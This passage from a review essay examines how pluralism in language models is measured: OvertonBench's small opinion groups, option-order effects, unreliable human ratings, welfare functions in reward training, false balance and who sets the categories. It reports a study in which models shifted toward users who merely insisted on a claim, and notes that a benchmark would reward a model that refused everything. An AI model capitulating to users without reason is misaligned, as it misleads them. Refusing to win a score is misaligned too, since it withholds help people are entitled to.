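The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on a map of world values, comparable to the distance between some countries. The exact positions therefore didn't hold up, but the broad finding did, since all ten models that answered enough questions fell on the "self-expression" side of the map with neutral prompts.

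The ratio can be high even when a model's answers are stable. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer to a question, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ would be tiny, so even very little noise could produce a high ratio. The ratio shows whether a question can distinguish between the models, not whether an answer they share is real.

The order of the options seems to affect models' answers more than the wording of the question does. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested four models on six datasets and found that consistency averaged 0.913 after paraphrasing a question but only 0.407 after reordering the options. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, reversing the options barely changed the models' average scores, which correlated at 0.93 with the originals. The two results may be compatible, since many individual answers can change while the average over a whole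 questionnaire stays about the same.

Comparisons between models can also hold when a change to the test shifts all their scores. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), switching 18 dilemmas from Korean to English shifted eight models' profiles by about 0.20 on average, but Claude Opus still gave less one-sided answers than Claude Haiku.

One way to correct for option order is to reverse the options for half the samples. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this after finding that order moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options removes the bias from the average but, as with the census questions, it can also hide how concentrated a model's answers are. Researchers should therefore also report how often a model's answer stays the same when the options are reversed.

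No single format suits every purpose. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten models and found that restricting the models' output gave the closest match to people's answers overall. Restricting output therefore helps researchers who want to simulate respondents, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model presents several views when a user asks an open question.

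### How many people are behind each view?

A score can also be unreliable because too few people contributed to it. OvertonBench had about 60 raters per question, so the score for a view held by 5 per cent of the population depends on about three of them.

Three people are too few for a pass-or-fail threshold. Suppose two-thirds of everyone who holds a view would give an answer a 5 and the rest would give it a 3. Their average would be 4.33, so the answer should count as covering the view. But a random group of three would average below 4 about 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for a group of 30.

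Some of OvertonBench's groups are smaller still. The method allowed groups of one, and some group sizes can be worked out from the coverage figures that Poole-Dayan and colleagues published for each political question. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the 61 participants fell into 13 groups. Several models covered two groups that together made up 82 per cent of participants, or 50 people. That leaves 11 people for the other 11 groups, so each of those groups represented one person's view.

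On that question, three models satisfied 50 of the 61 people and scored 0.15. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.38 because it also satisfied three of the 11 people who were each in a group of their own. An answer that satisfied only those 11 people would have scored 0.85. Some of them may hold rare views that deserve to be counted, but others may just have voted unusually on the ten or so statements they saw.

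The weighted score avoids this problem but creates the opposite one, because it can depend on whether a single large group passes the threshold. On climate policy, o4-mini and four other models each covered one of four groups, but o4-mini scored 0.80 because the group it covered was the large majority, while the others scored 0.05.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried thresholds from 3.6 to 4.0, but this can't show whether results for the smallest groups depend on the threshold. Two people's ratings can average 3.5 or 4.0 but nothing in between, so every threshold in that range gives the same result for them, as it does for a single person.

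Chance errors partly cancel out over 60 questions, so OvertonBench is better at comparing models' averages than at showing that a model omits a particular view on one question. With 600 people per question, a view held by 5 per cent of people would have about 30 raters. At three questions per person, covering all 60 questions would take 12,000 participants, which is another reason to recruit people with rare views deliberately.

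### The same benchmark with different questions

If coverage were a general ability, a model that did well on one set of contested questions should do well on another. OvertonBench's 15 political questions and 45 PRISM questions allow a test of this (ranks among the eight models in brackets):

| | Political | Political, weighted | PRISM | PRISM, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 (1) | 0.540 (1) | 0.395 (7) | 0.468 (8) |
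| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 (8) | 0.269 (5) | 0.492 (1) | 0.617 (1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 (7) | 0.177 (8) | 0.445 (2) | 0.530 (5) |

The political questions had more opinion groups on average (9.6 against 7.1), which may help explain their lower scores but not the changes in rank. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that Overton pluralism depends on the subject and is not a single ability.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of this. Across both question sets and both scores, the researchers made 32 comparisons between a model and the average. Nine showed statistically significant differences, while chance alone would produce one or two. But the evidence that o4-mini ranks first on one set and last on the other is uneven. Its weighted lead on the political questions is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0001), although two questions, on climate and gun control, account for about two-thirds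 of its lead over the next model. Its last place on PRISM is much less certain (p = 0.04), and it scored only 0.02 below the next-lowest model.

The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions. DeepSeek V3 comes first with political questions making up a quarter of the benchmark. If they made up half, o4-mini would overtake it, with an average of about 0.38 to DeepSeek V3's 0.36.

### Is neutrality the opposite of pluralism?

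OvertonScore seems to measure something different from perceived political neutrality. Across seven models, neutrality and coverage had a correlation of −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues infer a potential trade-off from this, since an answer that includes several views can look biased.

Seven models are too few to establish a relationship between neutrality and coverage. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Distinguishing a correlation of this size from zero would take about 24 models. Ranking the models gives a similarly weak result. The more neutral model had lower coverage in 13 of the 21 pairs and higher coverage in the other eight. Coverage scores based on 15 questions are also noisy, which could hide a stronger relationship.

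Even a real correlation could have another cause. A one-sided answer can make a large group feel well represented, as o4-mini's answer on climate policy did, so a model can look slanted and score fairly well without covering many views. A better test would have the same people rate several versions of one answer that differ in how many views they include but are equally balanced in tone.

Benchmarks of "value alignment" can give high scores to opposite behaviours. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses pairs of prompts that ask a model to explain why it believes one side of a public debate and then why it believes the other. A model scores well if its two answers take the same underlying position. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 69 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 25.

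Steerable pluralism sometimes requires a model to argue convincingly for either side, which would lower its VAL-Bench score. The benchmark's prompts are questions about the model's own beliefs, so a user might reasonably want a consistent answer. But refusing both prompts also earns full marks, so a model that refused everything could score 100 for alignment while covering no views.

### Did the raters have a preference to record?

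Human ratings have the same weakness if people make up an opinion when asked for one. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave different answers to the same political question at different times, as if many of them had no settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this may be true of much of the feedback used to train models. They say developers debate how to combine people's preferences before checking that the ratings reflect real preferences.

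They distinguish four kinds of rating. A person may have no preference and rate anyway, may form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind, may misunderstand or misuse the scale, or may have a genuine preference. They propose four tests to tell these apart:

- Ask the same person again later.
- Reword the question without changing its meaning.
- Change the order of the items.
- Ask several questions about the same value and see whether the answers fit together.

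PRISM allows a rough version of the first test. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 20 per cent of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

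The researchers classified 44 of the inconsistencies, all involving identical text, and judged that 57 per cent showed no real preference and 32 per cent showed one formed on the spot. They based this largely on the content, treating inconsistent ratings of a greeting as a sign of no preference and those of a contested subject as a sign of one formed on the spot. The percentages therefore depend more on what people were rating than on what preferences they had. PRISM also showed each response beside others, so a plain greeting might have scored 100 next to poor replies and 10 next to better ones.

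That objection applies less to the evidence from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such errors point in one direction rather than averaging out, because the less consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points lower. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. But the scale itself might produce part of the 13-point gap, because someone who rates almost every request near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale.

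This matters for pluralism because removing inconsistent raters could also remove a point of view. If people who are more tolerant of risky requests look less consistent for this reason, filtering would make the data seem cleaner but remove some of the disagreement the researchers wanted to preserve. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering improves the trained model.

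Researchers could test OvertonBench's ratings by asking a few hundred participants to rate the same answers again two weeks later. If a group's average often crossed 4 in either direction, its coverage result would mean little. Repeating the ratings wouldn't show whether participants interpret "represented" the same way. One person may feel represented when an answer mentions their view, and another only when it endorses that view. Both could rate consistently, so researchers would also need to ask people what they meant.

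### From survey answers to conversations

The most useful test of a pluralism score is whether it predicts what happens when people talk to the model. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) comes close to testing this. It gave four chatbots and 335 people a survey about value conflicts that measured "cognitive" pluralism, the ability to see merit on both sides, and "behavioural" pluralism, the willingness to preserve differences between people. The chatbots scored well above people on cognitive pluralism and about the same on behavioural pluralism, but below them on some moral issues, such as capital punishment.

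If the gap is real, a model can describe both sides of a dispute well and still favour a world in which one side gives way. But both scores came from the same survey. The "behavioural" score records what a chatbot says it would prefer in a hypothetical case, not how it treats a user who disagrees with it. The survey also tested old chatbots, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Other studies compare the values a model states with the choices it makes in described situations, and often find a weak relationship. *GYROval* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in one study and below 0.3 in another that used donation decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models' decisions in scenarios were much more stable across prompts than their descriptions of their own values. This is a reason to prefer scenarios for predicting behaviour.

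The measured gap between models' stated values and their choices also depends on the test. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models*, had 24 models rank 16 values in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to choose every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose between abstract values, probably because this removed comparisons on which it had no clear preference. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few decisive choices remained. Whether models appear to act on their stated values can therefore depend on when the test lets them decline to choose.

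A model's description of itself may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Models seem to have learned a general idea of how AI systems behave and to repeat it when asked about themselves. So a high score for stated pluralism might mainly show that a model has learned that assistants are supposed to be open-minded.

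None of these studies tests whether a coverage score predicts coverage in ordinary use. Researchers could collect real conversations in which users raise contested subjects, have several models answer the same messages, and ask people with different views whether the answers represent their views. If the models that lead on OvertonBench also did best in this test, the benchmark would have much stronger support. The conversations should include some in which users reveal their own opinions, because models tend to cover fewer views then.

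### What a score has to report

Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, which apply only to the setting tested, over general claims about a model's values. For o4-mini, a local claim would be that its answers to 15 contested political questions, each asked in one wording, left 36 per cent of opinion groups feeling mostly represented, according to about 60 American raters per question. Stating these conditions lets readers see what might change the result, which calling o4-mini "the most pluralistic model" does not.

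The claim also needs a margin of error that accounts for which people were sampled as well as which questions. OvertonBench's published intervals come from resampling questions. Resampling participants too, and regrouping them each time, would show how often a small group reappears as a separate view. Until then, reporting the number of people behind each view would let readers discount a result that depends on a single person.

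When testing a model, researchers should report results for several wordings and for reversed options, and say whether the model could stay neutral. They also need to report refusals and both-sides answers separately, because dropping them can change what the score measures. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their methods, as social scientists often do. This would make it harder to try several formats and publish only the most striking result.

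## Who decides which views count, and how much?

A pluralism score depends on moral choices even if it is stable, draws on enough people and predicts what happens in real conversations. Somebody has to decide which views an answer should include and how heavily to penalise it for leaving one out, and better data can inform those decisions but not settle them.

### What counts as reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues' tests for a reasonable view are evidence, popular support and any safety rules a developer adds, and these often conflict. Many people may believe a medical claim that the evidence contradicts, and a careful argument with good evidence may have few supporters. Evidence does very little to settle whether adult children owe their parents care.

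Using popular support to decide which views count requires a threshold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, clustering their answers and then polling again on which clusters are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, had no second poll and counted any opinion group, even a group of one, so the threshold was in effect one person in about 60. A threshold of 10 per cent would have removed the mixed position on gun control, which about 5 per cent of participants held.

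The roadmap also describes the opposite approach, in which researchers list the unreasonable answers and check whether a response contains any of them. A view is then accepted unless it has been listed as unreasonable, so one that nobody thought of is allowed rather than left out.

The argument for a developer's safety rule is that popular views can be cruel and the developer is responsible for what its product tells people. One objection is that outsiders can't easily see which views the rule excludes. *POW* (2025) proposes mapping the political positions that a model will and won't express, and treating the result as the model's Overton window. Such a map would let outsiders criticize the limits a developer has set, though it can't show that those limits are right.

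### False balance

Including more views increases the risk of false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a consensus clearly favours one. False balance often begins with an honest attempt to be fair. Coverage scores can encourage it because they give an answer as much credit for including a baseless view that some people hold as for including a well-supported one.

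Sorensen and colleagues reply that a model can state in its answer how much support each view has. In 2024 they noted that models were bad at this. Newer models estimate poll results fairly well, so stating popular support should be easier now, at least on questions that pollsters have asked.

However, stating the support may not be enough. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research from 2020 to argue that a verifiably false claim can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it. This is a good reason to leave some false claims out of an answer, but not the values people attach to them. An answer can reject the claim that vaccines cause autism and still explain why some people think parents, rather than the state, should decide about vaccination. A benchmark that treats a person's whole statement as one view cannot reward an answer for separating the claim from the value.

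### When the three forms conflict

Suppose people hold six views on a question, in shares of 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 per cent, and a model states one view per answer, at those rates. Its answers match the population's distribution exactly, with a total variation distance of 0, but each answer covers only one of the six views, a coverage of 0.17. Someone who asked the question six times would have only a 22 per cent chance of seeing the rarest view.

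Another model lists all six views every time. Its coverage is 1.0, but a reader can't tell the view that 40 per cent hold from the one that 4 per cent hold. Adding the percentages would fix this, but the model still wouldn't be distributionally pluralistic, because it would give everyone the same answer.

Steerable pluralism conflicts with the other two less directly, since a user who asks for the 4 per cent view has chosen to hear only that. But the developer still has to decide which perspectives a user may request, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that this raises the same difficulties as deciding what is reasonable. A developer could sensibly use different boundaries for the two, because a view too rare to include in every answer may be acceptable to explain on request.

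### From the average to the worst-off person

Sorensen and colleagues also propose jury-pluralistic benchmarks, which make the weighting of people explicit. Each member of a jury scores an answer, and a welfare function combines the scores into one number. The jury might represent a whole country, or it might deliberately favour some people, such as members of an online community who face more harassment than others. If $j_i$ is the score from person $i$, one family of welfare functions is

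$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight low scores get. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average. At $\alpha = 1$, where the formula itself is undefined, the function is the geometric mean (multiply the $n$ scores and take the $n$th root). As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the lowest score matters.

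Suppose three residents give two answers about car-free streets scores out of 10. One answer argues for more of these streets, and the other covers each side.

| | Scores | Average | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for expansion | 10, 8, 3 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Gives each side space | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

The first answer has the higher average score, and the second has the higher minimum. The ranking flips at an $\alpha$ of about 1.25, and the scores can't determine which side of that point is right. Counting satisfied people instead still requires choosing a threshold. If a score above 5 counts as satisfied, the second answer wins by three people to two, but if the cut-off is 7, the first wins by two to none. OvertonBench uses a threshold of 4, which is a choice of this kind, and its weighting of opinion groups, equally or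 by size, is another.

These functions also assume that people's scores are comparable, which PRISM's sliders gave some reason to doubt. Suppose the third resident is a harsh marker whose scores should be three times as high, at 9 and 18. The second answer then has the higher average, 10 to 9. The geometric mean still favours the first, because tripling one person's scores raises both answers by the same factor. If that person's scores should instead each be 2 points lower than they were originally, the geometric mean favours the second answer, while the average still favours the first.

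### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers use a welfare function, a rule for combining people's preferences, even if they never deliberately choose one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard way of training a reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers an answer to a random alternative. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to score every answer separately.

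Suppose 60 people out of 100 rank a case for expansion first, a balanced answer second and a case against expansion last. The other 40 rank the balanced answer first, the case against second and the case for expansion last. The case for expansion gets 60 per cent of the votes against each alternative, so its average score is 0.60. The balanced answer gets 40 per cent against the case for expansion and 100 per cent against the other alternative, so it wins with an average score of 0.70, even though most people rank the case for expansion first.

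This rule favours answers that few people object to, which may be a sensible compromise or merely bland. Many developers keep only the majority's choice from each comparison before training, and then the case for expansion wins. It would also win if the candidates didn't include the case against. Technical decisions about labels and candidates can therefore determine whose preference prevails.

The method of collecting data also limits which welfare functions a developer can use. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average, but the first has a higher geometric mean. If each person makes one comparison, half choose each answer, which is also what would happen if nobody cared either way. A developer with only these data can't tell whether one of the answers leaves half the people badly served.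 Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell, under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

### How much should each view count?

Proportional representation gives each view a weight equal to its share of the population. It counts every person once, and dividing a view into two doesn't increase its total weight. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, apply this idea to training by replacing the single reward model with a small weighted set. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70 per cent of the total weight should score it higher. Developers then train a separate version of the language model with each reward model. They can show a user answers from all the versions, pick the version that suits the user, or sample versions in proportion to their weights, so the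 same set can serve all three forms of pluralism.

The main objection is that cruel views get their share as well. The 2025 paper responds by proving that a developer can remove extreme outliers with a limited loss of accuracy. However, it defines an outlier as a reward model that disagrees with people's choices far more often than the best possible one does. This measures unpopularity, so removing outliers could delete a harmless minority view and keep a popular cruel one. Removing outliers also offers no protection when people split evenly over every pair of answers, because every reward model then disagrees with them half the time and none is an outlier.

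Giving each view equal space suits readers who are still deciding what they think. The number of people who support an argument doesn't make it better, and a rare argument is more likely to be new to the reader. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. If there are three positions on car-free streets, and one is to expand them with exemptions, that position gets a third of the space. If a researcher counts exemptions for residents and exemptions for deliveries as separate positions, together they get half.

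A researcher can reduce this problem by giving less weight to views that closely resemble each other. Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey describes a method for reward models that does this for near-duplicate answers, with a proof that adding another near-duplicate barely changes the rewards. But somebody still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

PRISM provides a strong argument for protecting the worst served, because its all-white panels chose models that were slightly better on average but worse for everyone else. The lowest score shows that kind of loss, which an average can hide. But choosing strictly by the lowest score lets one person overrule everybody. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 4 would beat 10, 10 and 3. In a large jury, the lowest score may also come from someone who misread the question. Using a moderate $\alpha$, or protecting groups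 instead of individuals, makes the rule much less extreme, though protecting groups requires deciding which ones.

Other people reject any such weighting because they think some values can't be traded off. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that real and legitimate human goods can still be incompatible. If religious duty and personal freedom have no common scale, a welfare function that exchanges one for the other gives a precise answer to a question that has none. But a model must still respond in some way, and any response will favour some values over others.

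Sorensen and colleagues' multi-objective benchmarks offer a partial solution. They report each score separately and rule out a model only if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. In the example of the three residents, this test would reject an answer with scores of 5, 6 and 3, because the balanced answer is at least as good for all of them. It wouldn't choose between the two answers in the table, which is consistent with the philosophical position but doesn't help the developer in the hardest cases.

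These positions may suit different uses. Wu and Bodhwani suggest that a tool for estimating public opinion should preserve the real proportions of views, while a tool for deliberation may give neglected arguments more prominence. They ask researchers to state whether they are estimating the distribution of human views or deliberately departing from it.

### Who writes the questions?

All of these positions take the list of questions and categories as given. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that collecting more preferences does not change that list. Mushkani uses the term "ontological flattening" for cases where a system turns a contested idea into a fixed category, treats the category as neutral and gives the people affected no real way to challenge it.

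One of Mushkani's examples is a project to predict how inclusive city streets are. Twelve people rated 60 locations, and a model trained on their ratings scored around 45,000 street images. Participants had linked inclusivity to ideas such as acceptance and belonging, but a model that uses only images can shift the meaning towards what looks attractive. More raters wouldn't fix this, because a photograph doesn't show whether people feel they belong. Mushkani wants the people affected to have a say in the categories, in how developers combine judgements, and in later revisions, including a right to appeal.

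Mushkani accepts that no system can work without categories, and regards simplification as legitimate when its scope is limited, its reasons are public, and people can see the dissent and ask for changes. Some methods also let people influence the framing. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, and participants in Collective Constitutional AI proposed their own rules, although researchers decided which ones to keep. Mushkani's criticism applies most strongly to fixed surveys. The evidence for it comes from three of Mushkani's own urban projects, and nobody has yet shown that the proposed procedures lead to better systems.

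### Should a model keep disagreeing?

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to scoring pluralism across many answers. If a model agrees with whatever each user believes, its answers may be as varied as its users' views, but no individual user encounters another view. They argue that disagreement must stay visible within a conversation, and that a model should change its position only for a reason.

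The test used 198 two-turn conversations in which the user first made a claim involving values, then insisted on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73 per cent of cases, and human coders judged that only 18 per cent of its changes had a principled basis. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved 81 per cent of the time, and the coders judged 11 per cent of its changes principled. Both models are now old. The finding fits with *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which found lower coverage when users revealed their beliefs.

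The figures probably overstate the problem. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards the user's view may have been right. The coders also had to count a change as capitulation whenever the reason for it was unclear.

A deeper objection is that people don't always want a debate. Someone who asks for help in living by their own religious tradition can reasonably expect an answer from within it, and a model that keeps raising objections would fail at steerable pluralism. Vishwarupe and colleagues could reply that their test concerns users who demand agreement, not users who ask for a perspective, but a model would often have to guess which of the two a user wants.

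Vishwarupe and colleagues also recognise that someone has to judge whether a change meets their standard. Their coders could call a change principled only if they could quote a passage from the model's reply to support that. The researchers worry that this rule favours people who argue from written evidence, and that coders could mistake deference to lived experience or an oral tradition for giving in. They suggest, among other things, scoring the same conversations under several stated standards of what counts as a good reason and publishing the differences.
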